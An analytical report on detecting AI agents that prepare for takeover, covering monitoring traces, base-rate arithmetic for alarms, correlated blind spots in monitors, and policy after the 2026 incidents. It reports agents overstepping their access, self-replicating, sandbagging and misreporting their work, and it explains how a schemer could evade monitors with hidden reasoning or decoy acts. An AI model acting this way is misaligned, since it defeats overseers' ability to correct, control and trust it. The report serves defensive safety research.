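Bollinger and colleagues consider two scenarios. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes and gathers resources, which they think would take abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated. In the second, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually goes beyond its intended role. As it proves useful, people check its work less and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. The second scenario resembles Cotra's story about Magma, in which the AI doesn't need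 to steal the access it wants. Investigators would have to watch how people respond to the agent as well as what the agent does.

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that an AI in one of these situations might leave, and rate each for how feasible it is to detect and how much it would reveal. They recommend concentrating on three kinds of signal. The first comes from user transcripts, like those the observatory collects. The second comes from computer infrastructure, where investigators would look for unexpected connections, copies of an agent appearing on new servers, and traffic to the companies that run the most advanced models. The third is a mismatch between what an agent reports to its operators and what it is doing.

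The interviewees thought an agent's output was the best behavioural clue, particularly when the agent does far more than a task requires or applies the skills of a state intelligence service to a trivial goal. They had less faith in timing, such as an agent working around the clock, because an agent can easily imitate human hours. The events of summer 2026 suggest that monitoring output is a good way to detect overreach but a poor way to detect takeover plans. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which was a clear mismatch between skill and goal, but they did it to pass a test.

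These ratings are expert opinion. Nobody has tested them against a real case of the kind the monitoring is meant to detect, because none had been confirmed by June 2026. Shaffer Shane also advised the study, so the study's high rating for user transcripts is not an independent endorsement of the observatory.

The study overstates how much outsiders could do alone. It argues that investigators could monitor all three kinds of signal with existing methods and without help from the leading AI developers. But it rates the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections or replication as low, and as high only if regulators can see private data. It also acknowledges that much of the most revealing evidence, such as internal logs, belongs to companies. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues more generally that the ability to detect loss of control has not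 kept up with what AI can do, even though developers moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents.

### Provider traffic and stolen weights

The interviewees had more confidence in network traffic to inference providers than in any other lead in the study. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it, and inference providers sell this as an online service. More and more of recent models' ability comes from long reasoning at the time of use, which takes a lot of computing power. Bollinger and colleagues argue that an agent as capable as the leading models must therefore send every step of its reasoning through one of a few cloud providers, a constraint they call the inference chokepoint.

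For the same reason, they consider stolen weights a less central concern than before. An agent with a paid account at a provider can use a leading model immediately, without stealing weights or getting the expensive hardware needed to run a very large model. On this view, investigators should focus more on what agents do with such accounts.

Model providers could help catch an agent that has left its original environment but still relies on a commercial model. A provider might notice an account that uses a lot of computing power and does not seem to belong to a real customer, and could then shut the agent off. It would need a clue like this to pick the agent out from an enormous amount of legitimate traffic. Bollinger and colleagues suggest billing anomalies as a second source of evidence.

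Watching this traffic would not help in at least two situations. The first is a rogue deployment of the kind METR studied, which would run on an AI company's own machines, so an outside observer might see no unusual traffic. The second is an agent that runs on a model with public weights. In Palisade Research's experiment, a Qwen model copied itself through three countries using only the servers it had broken into. Bollinger and colleagues accept that agents running entirely on local hardware leave the least for outsiders to see, and they worry that the opportunity for detection is shrinking.

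Stolen weights also matter more for a takeover than for other kinds of misbehaviour. A provider can close an agent's account in minutes, so to stay beyond human control the agent would need its own copy of a capable model and the hardware to run it, or some hold over the provider. Weight theft may no longer be the first thing a rogue agent would try, but it could still be one of the last steps before the agent became very hard to stop.

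### Which preparatory steps leave the least to find

Bollinger and colleagues group their traces by where an investigator would look. The table instead groups them by the four classes of preparatory step, but only roughly, because several traces could fit more than one class.

| Class of preparatory step | Traces most likely to reveal it | What an outsider could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring resources | Traffic to inference providers; procurement records and budgets; activity at an inhuman pace | A fair amount, because somebody usually gets a bill |
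| Gaining access | User transcripts; leaked keys and changes in public code; work that goes far beyond the task | Some of it, if a user notices or the code is public |
| Copying weights | Unexpected connections or replication; habits that identify an agent's servers, such as a preferred cloud provider | Little without regulators' access to private data, and much more with it |
| Learning how monitors respond | Plausible excuses that hide what an agent is really doing; odd patterns in its decisions | Almost nothing |

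The other two traces do not belong to any one class. Incident databases record all kinds of misbehaviour after it happens. Security reviews of a supplier's systems show what an agent could do there, but not whether it has done anything.

Learning how monitors respond leaves the least evidence of the preparatory steps, because an agent can do much of it by reading documents it needs for its work anyway. The published examples from X include many agents that gained access they should not have had and several that launched other agents, but no clear case of an agent testing a monitor. The closest example is a screenshot, which the researchers could not verify, that appears to show Claude's reasoning in coded text. A second model, assigned to summarise that reasoning for the user, refused to decode it.

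METR's results suggest that this kind of preparation was still difficult for models in early 2026. A model that cannot tell a good plan for evading a monitor from a bad one would have to experiment, and its failed experiments would appear in the logs. A better model might identify a good plan from the same documents without trying anything. The evidence would then be in its reasoning, as it was in Rein's notes. Only the developer could read that reasoning, and only if the model still wrote it down.

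## How much an alarm, or the absence of one, tells

People watching for preparatory steps have to decide how worried to be when a step leaves a trace and how far to relax when no trace appears. Both decisions depend on probabilities that nobody has measured for takeover plans. The calculations in this section therefore use invented inputs, but they show which inputs matter most.

### Ten plotters in ten million runs

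Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs. In 10 of them, an agent prepares for a takeover. In another 1,000, an agent oversteps its instructions, but only because it is trying to finish its task. A monitor catches 90% of the runs in each group and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| What the agent is doing | Runs | Share flagged | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing a takeover | 10 | 90% | 9 |
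| Overstepping to finish a task | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Nothing wrong | 9,998,990 | 0.1% | 9,999 |
| All runs | 10,000,000 | | 10,908 |

An alarm therefore has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of concerning a takeover attempt, which is about 800 times the one-in-a-million chance for a run picked at random. But the people who investigate the alarms will find nothing wrong in 11 cases out of 12, and almost all the rest will involve agents cutting corners.

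Catching all ten plotters instead of nine would leave the chance that an alarm points to a plotter at about 1 in 1,100. Cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would raise that chance to 1 in 112. Eliminating false alarms entirely would raise it only to 1 in 101, because the 900 alarms about overstepping are correct and would remain. To do better, the company would have to tell the agents' motives apart or train them to overstep less often.

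*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about intrusions into computer networks. Its example is a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor that catches every intrusion will raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms will be true. For two thirds of them to be true, the false alarm rate has to fall to 1 in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. If the monitor misses 30% of intrusions at that lower false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still true.

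Axelsson also worried that security staff would stop trusting their detectors. Based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, he thought most people would lose all faith in a device if half its alarms were false. He compared published tests of intrusion detectors with his requirement and found that several had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although the best came close. In the largest set of tests, detection rates also fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

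Those detectors are now very old, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) still found so many false alarms that it recommended analysing them as closely as real detections. An AI developer could learn from such an analysis that backups cause most alarms about large transfers, and stop flagging backups. The developer would then have to make sure that an agent could not disguise a copy of its weights as a backup.

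Real monitors of AI agents can raise alerts much less often than the one in the example. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of internal coding runs, and none at the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. However, a monitor can also raise few alerts because it ignores doubtful cases.

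Missed cases are harder to count. AISI repeatedly adjusted one of its monitors, which detects cheating, to reduce false alarms. It then estimated how many cases the monitor missed, using examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. For takeover preparation, a developer has only staged examples to test against, so of the figures in the table, it would know least about the 90%.

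### What further signs add

Before judging an alarm, investigators can check whether the flagged act did nothing for the task and whether it continued after the task ended, the two stronger signs suggested by the 2026 incidents. Suppose the first sign appears in two thirds of the takeover cases, 2% of the overstepping cases and 1% of the false alarms. Suppose the second then appears in half of the takeover cases that showed the first, 5% of such overstepping cases and 1% of such false alarms.

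| Signs present | Takeover cases | Overstepping cases | False alarms | Chance of a takeover plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm only | 9 | 900 | 9,999 | 0.08% |
| The act also did nothing for the task | 6 | 18 | 100 | 5% |
| It also continued after the task ended | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 61% |

Two extra signs raise the chance that a suspected AI is plotting from very low to better than even. But a company that waited for all three signs would miss seven of the ten plotters. It would do better to use the second sign to choose which cases to examine closely, because that cuts the number from 10,908, which may be too many for a small team, to about 124, which a small team can manage.

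Corroboration works this well only if the signs don't share an innocent cause. Suppose a faulty program makes some harmless agents repeat pointless commands and carry on after their tasks are done. If 80 of the 100 false alarms in the second row show the third sign for this reason, a case with all three signs has less than a 4% chance of being a takeover plan. An investigator who multiplied the odds as if the signs were independent would still put the chance at 61%.

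### Blind spots that cover every step

A plot with several steps gives a monitor several chances to catch it. If there are five steps and the monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. David Rein's expectation that Anthropic would soon catch a rogue model depends on this kind of reasoning.

A 20% detection rate could also mean that the monitor recognises the methods of only one agent in five. An agent that has found a way to disguise its commands, for example, will probably use it every time. In that case, the chance of detection is 20% for the whole plot, however many steps it has. The table includes an intermediate case, in which half of all agents are undetectable and the monitor has a 40% chance of catching each step by the others.

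| Steps in the plot | Independent chances | Half of agents invisible | One blind spot covers everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

The three monitors look identical in a test that uses single steps. To tell them apart, a developer would have to stage whole plots and see whether the same agents escape detection every time.

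A second monitor could catch what the first one misses, unless both have the same blind spot. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one collection of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Errors tended to be more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

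Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as correct, so graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. It warns that this could cause correlated failures as people rely more on AI to oversee AI.

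Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A company could instead investigate whenever any one of its monitors raised an alarm. This would make use of alarms raised by only a minority of monitors, which a majority vote discards. But if 15 monitors each wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of harmless runs, the company in the example would have about 150,000 false alarms to investigate instead of 10,000.

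Forecasts are perhaps a closer comparison, since a monitor also has to estimate how likely something is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging removes about 53%.

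None of these studies tested monitors on agents that were hiding something. Two models may make the same mistake about a point of law because they were trained on the same web pages, but that doesn't prove they would miss the same stolen password. Still, the results make it unwise to assume by default that models' errors are independent, particularly when a company uses one of its own models to monitor another. Checks of network logs and cloud bills probably miss different things than a model that reads transcripts does, because the wording of a transcript can't change the logs or bills.

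### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is a patient schemer, one that wants to take over and behaves well until it can win. The model works for some months under monitoring that has a 67% chance of catching a plot, and there is no alarm. For simplicity, assume that investigators always clear a harmless model.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be schemers. If all of them prepare, monitors catch 67, leaving 33 schemers among 933 models with clean records. The chance that a model with a clean record is a schemer is then about 3.5%. If only 30 of the 100 schemers prepare, monitors catch about 20, leaving 80 schemers among 980 models with clean records. The chance is then about 8%, only slightly below the 10% before monitoring began.

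| | 67% chance of catching a plot | 20% chance, because of one blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All schemers prepare | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| 30% of schemers prepare | 8.1% | 9.5% |

A clean record is about equally weak evidence whether most scheming models are taking no preparatory steps or the monitor has a large blind spot. The record doesn't show which is the problem. A better monitor would fix the blind spot, but it still wouldn't detect a scheming model that takes no such steps.

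The value of waiting longer depends on how many schemers ever prepare. If every schemer prepares in every period, and detection in one period is independent of detection in the others, the developer's 10% estimate falls to 1.2% after two quiet periods and 0.4% after three. But if 70 of the 100 schemers never prepare, no number of quiet periods can rule them out, and the estimate can't fall below 70 in 970, or 7.2%.

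Improving the monitor can make a clean record less reassuring. Suppose an upgrade raises the chance of catching a plot from 67% to 95%, but schemers learn of it and only 30% of them still prepare. A clean record then leaves a 7.4% chance that the model is a schemer, compared with 3.5% under the weaker monitor, when all schemers prepared. The upgrade may still be worthwhile because it has stopped most of the preparation.

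Axelsson also considered the absence of an alarm and saw no cause for concern. In his office network, an event that sets off no alarm is almost certainly harmless, however poor the monitor, because nearly all events are harmless. Similarly, a run without an alarm in the 10-million-run example has only about a 1 in 10 million chance of being takeover preparation, but with no monitor at all the chance would be only 1 in a million. A company could truthfully report that more than 99.999% of its unflagged runs involved no preparation for a takeover, even if its monitor caught nothing. That figure should not reassure the developer with a 10% suspicion about a whole model.

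The absence of alarms in tests before release is even weaker evidence, because developers run far fewer tests than users run tasks. If a model prepares for a takeover in one run in a million, 10,000 test runs have a 1% chance of including an example, while 10 million runs in real use would include about ten examples.

Jones, Tong and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast behaviours, including power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

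Researchers can also try to make a model produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a set of tests for such methods, found that no earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has shown the behaviour often enough and then trains a copy on those samples. For a behaviour that appears once in a million runs, collecting 100 samples would take about 100 million runs. Both approaches also assume that the tests include the kinds of situation that bring out the behaviour, but a patient schemer may be waiting for a situation that no tester has thought of.

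### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

Developers see some misbehaviour in every generation of AI models and have to decide what a change in the rate means. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model in 2026 that addresses this question. The model's main author, David Johnston, hopes something like it could eventually become part of an early warning system for loss of control.

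The model covers the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct later systems. Uncooperative labour is work that a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag and that tends to pass the same behaviour on to successors. EleutherAI estimates that developers currently observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of cases and assumes this is half of what occurs, so the uncooperative share starts at 5%.

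The amount of new uncooperative labour is proportional to

(1 − f) × (L + k × u).

Here u is the current uncooperative share, and k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. L is leakage, the uncooperative AI that well-meaning people and cooperative AIs produce by accident. f is the fraction of all misbehaviour that developers have learned to fix. They can only fix what they can see, which is the fraction m/(m + e), where m is the accumulated monitors, audits and corrections, and e is the accumulated ways in which misbehaviour escapes them. People and cooperative AIs add to m. Uncooperative AIs add to e, and so does ordinary growth, because larger and faster systems are harder to follow even if nothing in them is hiding.

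With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily defines as high risk. Raising k by 3–4% leads to a complete takeover by uncooperative labour, while halving the leakage or roughly tripling the monitoring keeps its share below 10%. Johnston puts little weight on the forecasts because they are very sensitive to leakage and self-propagation, both of which are poorly understood.

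EleutherAI reaches the 25% by treating all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which it accepts is not true today. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many AIs will plot a takeover. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%.

The model is more useful for judging how informative a warning sign could be. EleutherAI ran it with many different inputs, and 35% of the simulated futures ended well, with the uncooperative share below 10%. If observed misbehaviour was no higher than today at the point where AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do, the chance of a good outcome rose to 60%. If it was higher, the chance fell to 29%. Seeing no increase therefore multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 2.8, close to the factor of 3 that a clean record provides in the earlier example when every schemer prepares.

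Observed misbehaviour remains informative because uncooperative AIs need time to learn to hide it. If the share of AIs that are uncooperative jumps suddenly, the observed rate of misbehaviour should rise before they can suppress it. A gradual increase is harder to spot. EleutherAI concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety", because for every simulated future that ended well, it found one that ended badly in which the observed rate was always within two percentage points of the rate in the good one.

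Two of the model's assumptions are probably too favourable. The first is that corrections never fall on innocent work, which rules out the false alarms that were the main nuisance in the 10-million-run example. The second, made in the central case, is that developers would keep seeing about half of all misbehaviour as long as cooperative labour remained dominant. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let the UK AI Security Institute monitor frontier models are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

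A rising rate of observed misbehaviour may also just mean that the audits have improved. EleutherAI found that newer versions of the audits in Anthropic's model reports tended to find more misbehaviour in the same older models. It suggests keeping old models, along with records of their work, and auditing them again with each new method. Once new methods stop finding more, developers would have a good estimate of how much the original audit missed. They could then replace an assumed detection rate with a measured one, though only well after the original audit.

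Patient defectors, which are much like the patient schemers above, are a particularly hard case for such a system. Johnston's answer assumes that few exist at the start. If they do only one in 50 pieces of research, they can't stop the others from discovering how to detect them. If they try to spread, the much larger cooperative side will probably find the same method of spreading first, in its own tests. If they become more common without trying to, audits of old models should keep finding new misbehaviour for longer than expected. Johnston considers these replies plausible but not airtight.

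The first reply is weak if a single model does most of a company's research. All its copies would share the same disposition, so if one were a patient defector, nearly all would be, yet observed misbehaviour could be close to zero. Johnston accepts that developers need some other reason to believe they are starting from a good position, because the proposed system is meant to maintain that position and can't be used to check whether they are already in it.

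## What a visible partial defection provides that preparation does not

Suppose an AI agent steals a million dollars from its operator and spends the money on something only the agent wants. This partial defection would show people that the agent has aims of its own. It would also give engineers a real failure on which to test fixes, and it might persuade a company board or a parliament that had ignored laboratory studies to act. An all-or-nothing agent is unlikely to defect in this partial way, so people would have to get the same benefits from catching it while it prepares.

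### What an act shows about the agent's aim

When an agent steals for its own use, there is little doubt about whom it is serving. But an agent that saves a password may be plotting, cutting corners or tidying up, so investigators need further evidence of its purpose, such as concealment, persistence after correction, or gains the task did not require.

Concealment is more informative if investigators know who the agent was hiding from. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face break-in often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but very rarely about evading people. An agent that is cheating only has to fool the scorer, while one planning a takeover has to fool anyone who could shut it down. The distinction isn't perfect, because some agents gave their malicious uploads bland, dishonest descriptions that would also mislead a human reader.

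Persistence after correction shows how committed a model is to an action, but doesn't reveal its motive. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 often continued its attack after being corrected, but it was apparently still trying to solve its challenge. Persistence would be stronger evidence of another motive if the correction removed the ordinary one, for instance by cancelling the task.

Gains beyond the task can also have an ordinary explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack at its busiest hour. It found that 66 were broadly interested in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, which sounds like preparation. But 97 of the 100 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, so at least 63 of those 66 did too. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

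A developer could test the ordinary explanation by running the same model on a version of the task it can finish without the password. If the model still takes the password in most runs, the difficulty of the task was probably not the reason. But a cautious agent might recognise the rerun as a test and leave the password alone.

Openly improper acts need interpretation too. The Associated Press reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had filled in a form on a web page while carrying out its assignment, which was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected pages. Even specialists can misread a much larger event. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the three outside investigators admits wrongly assuming that the agents' main aim was to steal answer keys.

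Partial defections are also an unreliable way to discover the most dangerous aims, because an all-or-nothing agent avoids defecting partially. A preparatory step is harder to interpret, but once investigators establish its purpose, it is direct evidence about an agent that wants to take over.

### A real case on which to test repairs

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products against what the agents had done. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Engineers could run the same kind of test on a preparatory step that harmed nobody, if they had a full record of it.

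Developers would still need to know the agent's aim. If it took a password because its task was impossible, removing impossible tasks from the test might solve the problem, but that change would not stop an agent that was storing passwords for a takeover.

A more general objection is that repairs that work while failure is survivable may not work once it isn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, imagines two dozen differences between those two situations. Twelve appear early in a milder form, and developers notice them. They anticipate six more and reproduce them in tests. The last six take everyone by surprise. If those six changes break a third of the developers' solutions, Yudkowsky expects everyone to die.

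That conclusion depends on whether people need all of the solutions or just one. Suppose there are six, each with an independent two-in-three chance of surviving. If people need all six, their chance of success is (2/3)^6, or about 9%. If any one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)^6, or about 99.9%. One critic of Yudkowsky's argument had the second arrangement in mind, with several monitors, any of which could prompt people to shut the AI down. If the monitors shared blind spots, 99.9% would be far too optimistic.

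Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, also objects that engineers often test a safeguard in conditions unlike those in which it must work, so Yudkowsky needs to explain why this particular difference matters. He agrees that it would be foolish to trust an AI with power merely because it behaved well without any. But he thinks this is frightening mainly because the AI might be secretly working against people. If developers could rule that out, they would have much less reason to expect a sudden failure. He also doubts that two dozen things would change between the two situations, since machine learning seldom produces so many large jumps.

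Another participant in that exchange compared the AI to a satellite with a test mode and a launch mode that run quite different software. The satellite's owners may test it only in test mode and launch it only in launch mode. An AI could resemble this satellite because it may know whether an opportunity to take over is real.

Boaz Barak is more optimistic about learning from earlier problems. He argues that companies keep deploying more capable models in more settings, so AI safety does not face its real test on a single day, and people can use what they learned from past problems to solve new ones. He expects any tendency to act covertly to grow gradually too, which would give people time to notice it.

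In the discussion under Barak's review, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described how this could go wrong if AIs above ability level X can reliably hide their scheming, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. People could then study only schemers below X, but their fixes would have to work up to Y. Models just below X would be the most useful to study, but people would often fail to catch them. If the visible scheming stopped after a fix, engineers could not tell whether they had removed the scheming or made the model slightly better at hiding it. Barak accepted that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but still expected to learn something useful, even if it was that the problem was getting worse.

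Watching for preparation could let monitors detect schemers with too much self-control to defect openly. A model that avoids petty theft might still need a password for a takeover attempt, and monitors could catch it trying to get one. This would not answer Yudkowsky's objection, however, because a model caught preparing has not yet had a real chance to win.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to judge whether a repair worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Most of the evidence that Astra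 can hide misbehaviour comes from tests in which researchers asked it to evade monitoring, and other tests also found it better at respecting limits. Even so, some of the drop in flags could be due to better hiding.

Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that it probably couldn't catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. It also reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was already sabotaging safety tasks it disliked. In November, OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A model that does this could spoil the experiments meant to show whether a repair works.

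Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argues that a warning could be a trick. In one of his scenarios, a model attempts a takeover and fails. Researchers find that it never tries again if they add a certain sentence to its standing instructions, so they build a more powerful model and rely on the same sentence. If the first model behaved well only to make them trust that sentence, its failed attempt has made people less safe. Lermen also imagines an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere and stages a failed takeover so that frightened companies will stop training its rivals.

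An AI with no copy elsewhere and no successor that shares its goals would lose a lot by staging a failure, because its developer would probably retrain or delete it. It might risk less with a decoy preparatory step. For example, it could let monitors catch it using one stolen password so that they would close that route and stop looking. Investigators should therefore suspect a decoy more when an act was easy to notice than when the AI had tried hard to hide it.

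### Whether society would respond to preparation

A 2026 framework for predicting how society will respond to AI warning shots lists eight conditions an event must meet to bring about effective action. Its authors think people should already halt the development of more powerful AI. They apply the framework to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and conclude that it may well be that no warning shot would produce an adequate response. They leave for future work the case of an AI caught copying its own weights, so the assessments in this table are not theirs.

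| Condition | How well detected preparation meets it |
| --- | --- |
| The event is likely to happen | Uncertain, since it requires both an agent that prepares and a monitor that notices |
| It happens early enough | Well, unless the whole preparation takes only hours |
| It makes a strong impression | Badly, because there may be nothing to see except a log |
| It happens suddenly | Badly for a series of small signs, better for one attempted weight theft |
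| It surprises people | Less well after every similar incident |
| People attribute it to AI | Fairly well if the developer has good records |
| It turns people against further AI development | Badly, because better security looks like a sufficient answer |
| A suitable response is ready | Well, but only if people have agreed on one beforehand |

Past cyberattacks suggest that making a strong impression matters a lot. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, and the company shut its pipeline. The attackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but the shutdown led to panic buying and petrol queues, and the White House became involved. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was technically more sophisticated but left little impression outside the security profession. A stolen password that nobody used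 would probably make even less of an impression.

Serious harm does not guarantee a response either. According to the framework, COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. An AI that stole money or shut down a hospital would meet more of the conditions than one that stored a password, but the response might only be more spending on defensive AI.

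After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened, one person sees a narrow escape where another sees a minor, patchable bug. Each harmless repetition makes the danger easier to dismiss. Preparation is especially easy to mistake for a minor bug because the agent has not yet used what it gained.

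### What followed the incidents of summer 2026

The responses most clearly linked to the incidents were bills in the US Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that the two lawmakers cited the incident. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

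The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to the event that prompted it.

Timing alone is a poor guide to which bills were responses to the break-in. The FRONTIER Act, which would require AI developers to report incidents and accept outside reviews, was introduced on the same day as the kill-switch bill. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the FRONTIER Act to a draft its sponsors released on 4 June, five weeks before the break-in.

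Two later proposals are explicitly linked to the Hugging Face incident. The sponsors of a September bill on tracking and controlling AI agents cited it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley led a Senate hearing about the break-in. He and Senator Chris Murphy then proposed a law that would make developers liable if they neglected reasonable safeguards against hacking by their agents, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports.

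The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that the White House preferred a voluntary pledge to new rules, and President Donald Trump had called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what the party would do about AI. The incidents had persuaded some legislators to write bills, but passing them was proving much harder.

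It is less clear whether the incidents affected OpenAI's September decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* attributes the decision to internal tests, in which the model sometimes continued without permission and misreported what it had done. The summer's incidents may have made OpenAI stricter about such results, but the tests are enough to explain the decision. OpenAI also suspended training of its most powerful models in September, after a new incident. It called the GPT-6.1 decision a separate case, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*.

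On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The promise to share alerts would make sense as a response to the summer's incidents, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence, but the incidents may not have prompted it.

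### Acting before any harm

One obvious advantage of catching preparation, rather than waiting for a partial defection, is that nobody has to be hurt first. On 20 September, for example, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

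The agent may have had no aim beyond its task, but OpenAI acted without waiting to establish that it was planning a takeover. In June, its staff had seen agents scanning the network and using a message board, and had let the test continue. The most natural explanation for the change is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in between. If so, the company learned from a visible incident to take small signs seriously, which makes it harder to claim that small signs alone would have been enough to prompt action.

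Companies can also commit to a response before they know whether they will need it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous AI abilities, defines a "critical" level of skill in cyberattacks. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the model's release to do more safety testing when it realised that the model might reach this level. It also isolated such models more strictly, encrypted saved copies of them and introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

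This rule took effect without any AI misbehaving, but it concerned what the model could do, and a rule about preparation would have to concern what a model had tried to do. OpenAI also wrote the rule and judged its own compliance, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. Because the model had better abilities to sell, OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to find those safeguards sufficient.

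If a model tried to copy its weights, a rule for responding to preparation might require the company to stop every run of that model until outside experts had read the logs. People could agree on this rule in advance, without first agreeing on whether an incident was a narrow escape or a minor bug. The outside experts would matter because the company would have an incentive to choose the less alarming interpretation.

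The response also has to be acceptable if the alarm turns out to be false. Detected preparation is therefore best used to trigger quick, reversible measures inside a company, such as pausing a training run. More disruptive measures would need stronger evidence of the AI's purpose, which the company could look for during the pause.

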